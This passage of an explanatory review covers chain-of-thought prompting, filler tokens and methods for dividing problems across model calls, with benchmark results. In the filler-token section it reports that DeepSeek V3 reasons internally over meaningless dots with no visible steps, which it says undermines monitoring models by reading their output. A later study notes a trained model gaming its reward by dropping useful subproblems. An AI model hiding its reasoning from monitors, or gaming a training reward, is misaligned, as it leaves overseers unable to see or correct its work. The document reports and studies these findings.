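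These experiments don't prove that a best length exists. The longer prompts also required different content, so the extra errors could come from the checking rather than the length. Still, for these two models from 2024, the prompt that required the most checking generally didn't perform best.

### Does the content of the steps matter?

If steps helped only by giving the model more tokens to process, meaningless text should help just as much. Researchers test this with filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. Wei and colleagues tried dots in their original work on chain-of-thought prompting, and the model did no better than when it answered directly. Filler did not improve the answers of Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 either.

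In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that this failure is not inherent in transformers. They trained a four-layer model to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because the digits in each column add up to 10. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps.

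The dots help because the model can use each one to add a different pair of entries, and then look for a third entry that completes the sum. All these additions can happen at once. Dots don't help with the cups, where each position depends on the one before, because a dot doesn't carry a result back to the model's first layer. Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens still cannot solve any problem outside TC⁰.

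The skill was also hard to learn. The model needed training examples whose written solutions could be divided into parallel parts. Ordinary step-by-step solutions, where later steps depend on earlier ones, were not enough.

Some later models use filler without special training. In Greenblatt's tests, Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. Three hundred words of dummy Latin text worked equally well, as did repeating the problem. Calling the numbers "distractor tokens" made no difference, so the gain probably doesn't come from how the prompt describes them. Filler closed only about an eighth of the gap between immediate answers and answers with reasoning.

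The effect of filler varies a lot between models and tasks. DeepSeek V3 had no clear gain from it on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, but filler raised the model's accuracy from 31% to 61% on short systems of equations in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026).

Brauer and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity over the dots. On questions that add two facts, they could read the first fact at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually still there but the sum was missing. They then copied the internal activity at the dots from one system of equations to another, which changed the second answer about 35% of the time. The model was therefore using the dots, although a person reading the output would see no reasoning. This is a problem for anyone who monitors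 models by reading what they write.

Extra tokens can help regardless of their content, so a gain from chain-of-thought prompting doesn't by itself show that the model needed every step it wrote. The content may still matter. Li and colleagues cite studies in which prompts helped even when their worked examples contained incorrect reasoning, but these don't show that the content of the model's own steps is irrelevant, because a model can ignore a bad example and write correct steps.

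The internal evidence also suggests that filler and written reasoning work differently. When DeepSeek V3 processed filler dots, it formed intermediate values in the same order of layers as in a direct answer, but across more positions. When it wrote out its reasoning, it formed each value just before writing it down, and could then use the written value as input for the next step.

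## How is a model prompted to divide a problem?

Chain-of-thought prompting normally produces all the steps in one response, while most decomposition methods spread them over several calls. In each call, a program sends the model a prompt and gets text back. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so its only input is the current prompt. The methods differ mainly in how the program builds the prompts and uses the replies.

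### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took the method's name from educational psychology, where it means teaching a skill through a graded series of prompts. Their method has two stages:

1. **Decomposition.** The prompt contains examples of problems with lists of subquestions, followed by the new problem. The model returns a list of subquestions for it.
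2. **Solving.** The program sends the subquestions one at a time, with the original question last. Each prompt contains some worked solutions, the problem, the earlier subquestions with the model's answers, and the next subquestion. The last reply is the final answer.

The table applies this to the pencil problem, using the format of Zhou and colleagues' prompts for word problems. The replies are what a model would return if it made no mistakes.

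| Call | New text in the prompt | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils, gives 5 pencils to each of 18 pupils and puts a third of the rest in a cupboard. How many are left? | To answer the question "How many are left?", we need to know: "How many pencils did the school buy?", "How many pencils did the pupils get?", "How many pencils remained after that?", "How many pencils went into the cupboard?" |
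| 2 | How many pencils did the school buy? | The school bought 6 boxes of 24 pencils, which is 6 × 24 = 144. The answer is 144. |
| 3 | How many pencils did the pupils get? | Each of the 18 pupils got 5 pencils, which is 18 × 5 = 90. The answer is 90. |
| 4 | How many pencils remained after that? | The school had 144 pencils and gave away 90, which leaves 144 − 90 = 54. The answer is 54. |
| 5 | How many pencils went into the cupboard? | A third of the 54 pencils went into the cupboard, which is 54 / 3 = 18. The answer is 18. |
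| 6 | How many are left? | There were 54 pencils and 18 went into the cupboard, which leaves 54 − 18 = 36. The answer is 36. |

The prompt for call 4 also includes the full problem and the first two subquestions with their answers. The model can therefore read 144 and 90 in its input and only has to subtract.

These are the same five calculations as in a chain-of-thought answer, but the model lists the questions before it does any arithmetic. Mistakes still carry over into later calculations.

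Zhou and colleagues got their most striking result on SCAN, which tests whether a model can translate commands into sequences of actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In the hardest version, the test sequences are longer than those in the training data. On these, code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, correctly translated 99.7% of the commands with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting. Both prompts had the same 14 examples of translated commands, and the least-to-most prompt also had 8 examples of how to split a command.

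SCAN commands are easy to split because they follow a small, fixed grammar. Finding the right subquestions is harder on GSM8K, where least-to-most prompting had a small advantage over chain-of-thought prompting. With one worked example, least-to-most prompting scored 62.4% and chain-of-thought prompting scored 60.9%. The gap was larger on problems that take at least five steps, at 45.2% to 39.1%. With several examples from GSM8K's training problems, chain-of-thought prompting was slightly ahead, at 68.6% to 68.0%.

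Zhou and colleagues found that when a person wrote the subquestions, the model could solve almost all the problems it had failed. This suggests that the model was better at answering subquestions than at choosing them. But they point out that a person who has found the right subquestions has essentially solved the problem.

### One question at a time

Least-to-most prompting fixes the list of questions at the start. Self-Ask, introduced in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022), has the model generate each question after answering the previous one. The model first determines whether follow-up questions are needed. If so, it generates and answers them, then answers the original question.

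For the earlier question about the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, the model would generate the follow-up question "How old was Tesla when he died?" and the answer 86, then the question "Which element has atomic number 86?" and the answer radon. The model can generate all of this in one response, so Self-Ask needs only one call. Alternatively, a program can stop the model after each follow-up question and insert an answer from a search engine.

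Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on questions that combine two facts about celebrities or other encyclopedic topics. The models consistently failed some of these questions even when they could answer both parts separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines this "compositionality gap" as the share of cases in which a model gets both steps right but the combined question wrong. It also finds the gap in newer models, including Llama 3. However, Greenblatt's tests of direct answers showed that some later models can combine facts much more often without help.

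Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, also generate one question at a time, but they send each question to a separate prompt or tool. Suppose the task is to join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan" with a space:

1. The program calls a "decomposer", a model whose prompt shows how to divide such tasks. It returns a question, "What are the words in 'Jack Ryan'?", and the name of the prompt that should answer it.
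2. The program sends the question to that prompt, which has its own examples of splitting text into words. The reply is a list containing "Jack" and "Ryan".
3. The program adds this list to the decomposer's prompt and calls it again. The decomposer now asks for the first letter of each word, and the program makes a separate call for each one.
4. After receiving "J" and "R", the decomposer asks another prompt to join them. The result is "J R". The decomposer then writes an end marker, and the program returns the last answer.

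A specialised prompt can divide its own task further. GPT-3 had trouble finding the letter at a given position in a word, so Khot and colleagues split this into listing the letters with their positions and then picking the one at the right position. A prompt can also call itself. To reverse a list, the decomposer splits it in half, reverses each half by the same method and joins the reversed halves in the opposite order. The halving stops at three items, which the model can reverse reliably with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

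With another 2022 version of GPT-3, this method stayed close to 100% accurate at joining letters as the lists grew, while chain-of-thought prompting became less accurate. Khot and colleagues also put the detailed procedure into a single chain-of-thought prompt. That prompt did worse than the separate prompts, so the gain did not come only from describing smaller steps.

Some of their gains came from extracting the answer rather than from better reasoning. On GSM8K, they kept the chain-of-thought method unchanged and added a prompt that extracts the final number from the response. This raised accuracy from 36% to 50.6%, a much larger gain than least-to-most prompting achieved on the same benchmark. When a method with several calls beats a single response, part of the improvement may come from a more cleanly formatted answer.

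### Proposing and abandoning partial solutions

The methods above follow one line of work to the end. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, have the model propose several next steps, rate them and continue with the best. Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player uses four numbers and basic arithmetic to make 24. Yao and colleagues chose one equation as the size of a step. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the method works like this:

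1. A proposal call receives the four numbers and returns possible first equations. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. Rating calls receive each set of remaining numbers and return "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" for the chance of reaching 24. The model rates each set three times.
3. The program keeps the five best partial solutions, drops the rest, and repeats the process for the second and third equations.
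4. A last call writes out the best solution, such as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

In this version, the program never returns to a partial solution it has dropped. For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a version that can go back. The model fills in the most promising word and continues until it judges one of the remaining clues impossible. The program then returns to an earlier state of the grid and tries another word.

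In May 2023, Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, compared with averages of 4.0% for chain-of-thought prompting and 7.3% for direct answers.

But Tree of Thoughts generated about 5,500 tokens per game, compared with fewer than 70 for one chain-of-thought attempt. A fairer comparison allows chain-of-thought prompting 100 attempts per game and counts the game as solved if any attempt is right. This raised its score to 49%, so extra computation accounts for much of the difference, but probably not all of it. About 60% of chain-of-thought attempts had already failed by the first equation, and a method that can drop a bad first step has a clear advantage in those cases.

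The method also depends on the model's ratings. In the crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct but rare words. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". On 100 GSM8K problems, a simple version of Tree of Thoughts scored 90%, compared with 86% for chain-of-thought prompting, a difference of four problems that could easily be due to chance.

Some later models do this kind of search without a program to manage it. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a game much like the Game of 24, and it checked its attempts and backtracked within one response. Its success doesn't show how well models of that size search in general, because it was trained on that game.

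### Tracking which parts need which results

Tree of Thoughts branches into alternatives, and the final answer uses only one of them. The method of Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, branches into parts that the program later combines. The model labels each part and marks where it needs the result of another. In this notation, the pencil problem could become:

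- [P-1] What is 6 × 24?
- [P-2] What is 18 × 5?
- [P-3] What is {P-1} − {P-2}?
- [P-4] What is two thirds of {P-3}?

A scheduler, an ordinary program, holds back P-3 until it has the results of P-1 and P-2, then inserts the numbers and sends "What is 144 − 90?". P-1 and P-2 don't depend on each other, so they could run at the same time, though Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues did not test this.

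The method uses three kinds of call:

- **Split.** The prompt contains the current problem and some examples of splitting. It tells the model to divide the work among a limited number of workers who will not see the original problem. The model returns a list of parts or "This is a unit problem", and the program makes the same call for each part.
- **Solve.** The model solves a problem that needs no further splitting, for example with chain-of-thought prompting.
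- **Merge.** The model receives a problem, its parts and their solutions. It combines the solutions and may correct any mistakes it finds.

A split call doesn't show the model how the current problem arose, so every part must include all the data it needs. If the model writes a reference incorrectly, a later call might receive "Reverse the following list:" with no list. The merge call can sometimes make up for this error, because it includes the problem that the parts came from. In the cases Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues observed, the model ignored the faulty parts and tried to solve the whole problem directly.

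They tested the method with Llama 3 70B on the task of taking the letter at a given position in each word of a list and joining the letters. They gave chain-of-thought prompting several attempts per problem so that both methods used similar amounts of computation. When the examples in the prompt came from other kinds of tasks, decomposition began to outperform chain-of-thought prompting once lists reached somewhere between 10 and 20 words.

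On lists of 10 words, decomposition gave the right answer 85% of the time, and chain-of-thought prompting did at least as well. On a similar task with lists of the same length, the version of GPT-3 that Zhou and colleagues tested had scored 39.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and 76.4% with least-to-most prompting. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the number of attempts differ, but by 2024 a good model no longer seemed to need decomposition for lists of that length.

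On the longest lists, decomposition did better than chain-of-thought prompting but still badly. At 90 words it was right 11% of the time, even though all of the splits, 90% of the solutions to small parts and 81% of the merges were correct. Each problem took about 26 calls, so there were many chances for an error. If ten steps are each right 90% of the time and nothing repairs a mistake, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. With examples from the task itself, accuracy at 90 words was 45%.

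### Writing code that calls the model

In the methods so far, the whole problem goes into a prompt, so it has to fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, get around this by keeping the input outside the prompt:

1. A program stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The model receives only basic information, such as the input's length, its first few words and how to access the rest.
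2. The model writes code to search the input or cut it up. The code can also call a model on any piece, and a short loop can make a separate call for every line of a long document.
3. The program runs the code and tells the model how much output it printed and how that output begins. Full results stay in variables.
4. The model writes more code until it has stored a final answer.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini to process the pieces. In the table, "code only" means the model could write code, but that code could not call a model. Scores on the first two benchmarks are percentages of correct answers. Scores on the third range from 0 to 100 and measure how well the model's list of results matches the correct list.

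| Benchmark | GPT-5 alone | Code only | Code that calls a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about large collections of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Classifying nearly every entry in a long list and combining the results | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Finding pairs of entries that meet a condition | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

For questions about code and for finding pairs, most of the gain came from storing the input and writing code, without dividing the problem among model calls. The calls mattered more when the model had to classify entries by meaning. Without them, it had to match keywords instead.

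Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on a set of long reasoning problems with interdependent parts. It solved 38.7% unaided, 50.6% as a recursive language model, and 65.6% when the prompt also gave hints on how to divide the problems.

Results varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. Without hints, the recursive version raised the chess score from 36.6% to 93.0% but lowered the mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6% and the computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. With hints, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the computer science score to 46.0%. GPT-5.2 evidently still had trouble choosing a good way to divide problems in those two subjects. The chess gain could have come largely from running code, which the unaided model could not do.

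### How do the methods differ?

| Method | Who chooses the split? | In sequence or in parallel? | What can a call see? | How does it merge results? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least-to-most | The model, once at the start | Sequence | The problem and all earlier answers | The last call answers the original question |
| Self-Ask | The model, one question at a time | Sequence | Everything so far | The model writes a final answer |
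| Decomposed Prompting | The model, following examples for that task | Mostly sequence, though it can handle list items separately | The decomposer sees all questions and answers, and other prompts see only their own question | A specialised prompt or tool |
| Tree of Thoughts | A person sets the size of a step, and the model proposes steps | Rounds in sequence, though ratings within a round could run in parallel | One partial solution, or several when the model votes between them | The program keeps the best and drops the rest |
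| Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies | The model, at each level | Either in principle, but tested only in sequence | Its own part, or all the parts and results when merging | A separate call to the model |
| Recursive language models | The model, in code | Either in principle, but tested only in sequence | Whatever the code sends | Code or the model |

Even when the model chooses the split, it usually depends on examples or hints from a person. These don't always transfer well between tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that a prompt for splitting arithmetic problems didn't work for splitting commonsense questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Plan-and-Solve prompting needs no such examples, only an instruction to make a plan and carry it out.

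Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, instead have an expert decide how to divide the problem. For example, to decide whether a statement is hearsay, a model extracts facts such as whether it was made outside court. A rule engine, a program that applies fixed logical rules, then checks those facts against the legal definition. Across eleven models and three subject areas, this did better on average than giving the models worked examples. The method suits tasks whose rules are known in advance, but an expert has to write them first.

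Including more information in each call makes it less likely that something needed is missing, but it lengthens the prompt. Least-to-most prompting repeats every earlier answer, so no result gets lost, but the prompts grow with each step. Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies keeps prompts short but fails if the model leaves something out of a part's description. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that work on each subproblem in a fresh context and return only the answer. This also keeps the main context short, but the model can't later check how it reached that answer.

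Merging can cause many of the errors. Almost a fifth of Llama 3's merges were wrong on the 90-word problems, even though joining lists of letters takes one line of code. A program is safer when the results have a predictable form, like numbers or lists, but a model is still needed to combine several pieces of prose into a coherent argument.

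## When does dividing a problem help?

Dividing a problem into steps creates more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is *p*^*n*. At 99% accuracy per step, a model finishes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

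Dividing a problem also adds steps, since the model has to split it and merge the results. At 95% accuracy per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time. If splitting and merging bring the total to twelve steps, accuracy per step has to rise to 95.8% to match that rate. Dividing therefore helps only if it makes the steps more reliable or makes mistakes easier to catch.

### How mistakes accumulate

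*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that a model with per-step accuracy *p* can finish about ln *s* / ln *p* steps with probability *s*. For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore make a model usable on tasks ten times as long.

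However, real models' accuracy doesn't stay constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to add that word's number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but when it had to answer without written reasoning, over half of its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns.

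Part of the decline came from the conversation getting longer, and part from the model's own mistakes. The larger the share of wrong totals the researchers put into the earlier turns, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before each answer did not. Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in a single turn. In September 2025, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps this way, and Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432.

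So *p*^*n* overestimates the chance of success for a model whose mistakes lead to more mistakes, and underestimates it for tasks where a later step can repair or ignore an error. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of AI systems that gather information over many steps, 36.9% of the runs that ended in a correct answer contained at least one error.

### Solving independent parts separately

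If a model's mistakes affect its later steps, one remedy is to solve the parts of a problem separately. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) studied this approach in *An Examination on the Effectiveness of Divide-and-Conquer Prompting in Large Language Models*. In their method, one call splits the input into parts, such as the sentences of a summary, separate calls solve the parts, and a last call merges the answers. If a part is still above a set size, the program splits it again. Unlike in least-to-most prompting, the model solves each part without the answers to the others.

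Their opening example is a news article about the crash of a Germanwings plane and a three-sentence summary of it. In the article, a prosecutor says he knows of no video from the plane, but the first sentence of the summary claims that investigators have recovered one. When the model judged the whole summary, it found no contradiction and even wrote that the article confirmed the video. It found the mistake when it judged the first sentence separately.

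In principle, this method can't solve anything that chain-of-thought prompting can't. A model could write the split, the partial answers and the merge in a single response, which would be a chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the method can solve problems that a model can't solve by answering directly, using the complexity classes that explain why writing out steps helps in general.

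The practical advantage is a shorter context. Suppose the model has to check ten sentences against a source of 1,000 tokens and writes 100 tokens about each. In a single response, each token it writes follows about 1,500 earlier tokens on average. With a separate call for each sentence, the average is about 1,050, because each call contains the source but none of the other nine answers. In general, for a source of *C* tokens and *k* answers of *r* tokens each, the average falls from *C* + (*kr* − 1)/2 to *C* + (*r* − 1)/2.

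This saving is relatively small when the source is long. The more important benefit is probably that a wrong judgement about one sentence can't influence the judgement of the next. The experiment with running totals is good evidence that such influence exists.

Zhang and colleagues recommend the method for tasks that are too hard for a direct answer, contain many independent parts, and tend to produce errors along the way. They expect no gain on adding large numbers, which is too easy, or on planning, where each step depends on the one before.

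Multiplication meets their conditions. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, the model can split each number in half and work out four products separately:

- 12 × 56 = 672
- 12 × 78 = 936
- 34 × 56 = 1,904
- 34 × 78 = 2,652

The merge step shifts these products by the right number of places and adds them: 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this method gave answers closer to the correct digits than any other prompt tested. On addition, neither dividing the problem nor chain-of-thought prompting clearly beat answering directly.

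The fact-checking results are more interesting because a calculator can't do the task. HaluEval contains summaries with invented details. For SciFact, the researchers had GPT-4 expand scientific claims into short articles, some of them false. The table shows GPT-4's results. Precision is the share of flagged texts that were false, and recall is the share of false texts the model flagged.

| Method | HaluEval precision | HaluEval recall | SciFact precision | SciFact recall |
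| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 93% | 49% | 94% | 55% |
| Chain of thought | 90% | 59% | 94% | 61% |
| Least-to-most | 91% | 60% | 85% | 65% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 76% | 64% | 89% | 68% |
| Parallel division | 85% | 70% | 77% | 86% |

Parallel division found many more of the false texts and had the best combined score for precision and recall on both benchmarks. But it also raised more false alarms than direct answers did. This is expected, because the merge step rejects a text if any sentence is judged to contradict the source. If a model wrongly flags 2% of correct sentences, it will reject about 18% of correct ten-sentence texts. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

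The experiments have some weaknesses. It isn't clear how strictly Zhang and colleagues separated the calls, because the prompt they print for checking sentences refers to "a set of statements" and asks the model to go through them one by one. Their argument that fact checking is too hard for direct answers is also weak. It shows that a very hard computing problem can be written as a pair of texts to compare, but that is little evidence of how hard ordinary news articles are to check. The models also date from 2023 or so, so the scores themselves are out of date.

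### A million steps without a mistake

Small parts are also easier to check. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this in a system called MAKER, which they applied to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, then failed almost completely as the number grew.

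MAKER makes separate model calls for every move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The calls contain none of the earlier history, so old mistakes and a long context can't interfere.

That still leaves more than a million chances to fail. MAKER therefore asks for the same move several times and stops when one answer has *k* more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability *p*, and all its mistakes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

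*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

This is the worst case for a given *p*, because mistakes spread over several wrong answers would do less harm. The chance of a perfect run is this probability raised to the power of the number of moves. The table shows the result for *p* = 0.99 and 1,048,575 moves.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
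| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | about 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | about 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong move about 99 times less likely, so very long tasks need only slightly more voting. At the same accuracy, a required lead of five votes (*k* = 5) would give about a 90% chance of completing a billion moves without an error.

The real run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. The model made about one mistake per 1,000 moves, so *k* = 3 was enough for about a 99.9% chance of success. The run took more than three million calls and finished with no wrong moves.

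Voting is much cheaper on single steps than on long answers, because a long answer is rarely entirely right. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, at 99% accuracy per step, giving each call 100 steps instead of one would multiply the total cost by about 2.7, and giving it 1,000 steps would multiply it by about 23,000.

The voting formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which was not quite true. If they had been independent, only one or two moves in the whole run should have received wrong answers in both of the first two votes. The number was clearly higher when the program accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. MAKER discards both kinds and samples a new answer. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused early on and then circular.

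One move still took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues show, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one, so it moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. The right answer eventually won, but a slightly harder position could have made the run fail. When a model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time, more votes make the right answer less likely to win. With *p* = 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time at *k* = 3 and less than 2% at *k* = 10.

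*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) likewise attributes MAKER's success to combining small steps with checks, which stops errors from building up. But its proofs cover fixed logical checks, not votes among random samples, so they support the general design more than MAKER's particular method.

The most important limit is that Meyerson and colleagues supplied the division in advance. They defined a step as one move, and they prompted the model to move the smallest disk clockwise if the previous move didn't involve that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. They did this to test whether a model can carry out instructions reliably. MAKER is very strong evidence that it can, given enough votes, but it doesn't show that a model can find such a division for a new problem. They also acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle without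 a language model.

In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1 mini chose how to divide the problem. It proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler tasks, voted on the proposals, and did the same for each part. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is promising, but there are well-known ways to divide a multiplication, and they surely appeared in the model's training data.

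### Training a model to divide

Prompting a model to divide a problem can easily do harm when the problem has no ready-made division. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared division with chain-of-thought prompting on four sets of competition mathematics problems. To divide a problem, one prompt asks the model for at least three subproblems, which don't need to be independent. A second prompt contains the original problem and the subproblems, and asks the model to solve the subproblems in order and then the original.

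They then trained the models by reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model produced four different divisions and made eight attempts with each. An attempt earned a reward if its final answer was correct. A division earned one if it was in the right format and led to at least one correct answer, unless no division of that problem had done so. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on ordinary chains of thought.

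The table shows Pass@1, the average score for a single try. In the results after training, each column shows a model trained and tested in the same style.

| Model | Chain of thought | Division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 37.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-4B after "Deep" training | 49.9 | 51.3 |

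Before training, both models did worse when they divided problems, and Qwen2.5-7B almost never got an answer right. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier training, which had taught them to solve problems step by step rather than by following a list of subproblems.

Chain of thought scored higher than division before training, and division scored higher after it. The gap after training was 8.6 points for Qwen3-4B, but 5.2 of those points came from chain-of-thought training lowering the model's score. Qwen3-4B trained on division scored only 3.4 points higher than the untrained model did with chain of thought.

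The gap shrank to 1.4 points in the "Deep" setting, which used only hard problems and allowed longer answers in both training and testing. The tighter length limit may have hurt chain-of-thought training more, because its answers were longer and more often cut off, but the problems also changed, so it is hard to be sure. The gap was also small, at 1.3 points, when both versions first learned from solutions written by a much larger model.

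Division had a clearer advantage when the model could try repeatedly. In the Deep setting, at least one of 32 tries was right 81.6% of the time with division and 76.9% with chain of thought. With a budget of 1,024 tries per problem, many different divisions with a few tries each worked better than a few divisions with many tries each. Different subproblems seem to lead the model to different approaches. But repeated tries help a user only if something can pick out the right answer.

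It is also unclear whether the trained model solved the problems in parts. When the researchers rewarded only answers that explicitly worked through every subproblem, the share of answers in that format rose from 42.6% to 92.1%, but Pass@1 fell from 51.3 to 45.2. The better model skipped the format more than half the time, so its subproblems may have worked largely as hints about how to approach the question. The researchers also had to require at least three subproblems, because without a minimum the model learned to stop producing useful ones and solve the problem directly.

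### Conditions for a useful division

In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) split texts of 128,000 tokens into chunks, processed each chunk in a separate call and merged the results. They describe the quality of the result as a product of three factors: how much information survives the split, how well the model handles each chunk, and how well it merges the results. If each factor is 95%, the result reaches about 86% of the ideal score. A single call avoids the losses from splitting and merging, but models become less accurate as the text gets longer.

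Splitting the input into chunks helped models from 2024 summarize texts, answer questions about long texts, and do tasks such as finding the fifth-smallest number in a list. It failed when the model had to identify a masked character in a script, because the clues were spread over the whole dialogue and couldn't be understood from any single chunk. Newer models handle long texts better, so splitting probably only starts to help at greater lengths than it did for the 2024 models.

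The same contrast appears when the parts go to separate AI agents, models that act through tools over many steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides naturally into separate questions, one kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each move limits the next, every kind of team scored lower, by 39% to 70%. These are relative changes, so a large percentage can mean a modest number of points.

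Chen, Qin and colleagues (*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a model to write sub-questions and rewarded it when they helped a second model reach the right answer at least once. Adding these sub-questions to the prompt made several models more likely to solve a mathematics problem within a given number of tries. Detailed sub-questions were better at improving single-try accuracy, while broad ones were better at raising the chance that at least one of several tries would succeed. The sub-questions contained no new facts, so the models evidently had the necessary knowledge but often failed to combine it.

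The ability to solve the parts can matter even more than how well the problem is divided. In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) paired Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on mathematics problems, with one model writing the plan and another carrying it out. A larger solver improved accuracy much more than a larger planner did. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' success with subquestions written by a person, because a person can divide a problem much better than a somewhat larger model can.

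**Ease of checking.** Voting worked in MAKER because correct answers always matched exactly. Two paragraphs of an essay can both be good without matching, so a model has to judge them, and its judgement may be poor, as GPT-4o's was in the o1 study. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the individual steps of AI agents, found that the models overlook small errors in long texts and reject correct steps by applying rules that don't exist.

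An imperfect check can be better than none. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams whose members worked separately and simply pooled their results amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. A central agent that checked results before combining them reduced the factor to 4.4.

**Merging errors.** A merge can fail even if every part is correct. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list split into two chunks, one containing 3, 9 and 12 and the other 5, 7 and 20. If each call returns the second-smallest number in its chunk, the merge step receives only 9 and 7 and can't recover the right answer, 5. Each call has to return its two smallest numbers instead. Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the instructions in this way before the work began, which clearly improved the results.

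Extra calls also cost money. Using GPT-4o mini, Liu and colleagues tested a method that plans subtasks, notes which ones depend on others and runs each in its own call. On a task that asks for a story containing the answers to five trivia questions, it scored 64.3, compared with 49.6 for chain-of-thought prompting. This task favours dividing the problem because the questions are independent. On GSM8K, the same method scored 90.8, compared with 93.5 for chain-of-thought prompting. It used about four times as many tokens as methods that need only one response, and a simpler planning method used up to ten times as many.

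Dividing a problem is harder to justify when a model already does well without help. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in scores, so this figure is a rough guide at best. Many methods for dividing problems also predate today's reasoning models, and *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) treats their use with newer models as an open research question.

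## Can a model improve its own answer by revising it?

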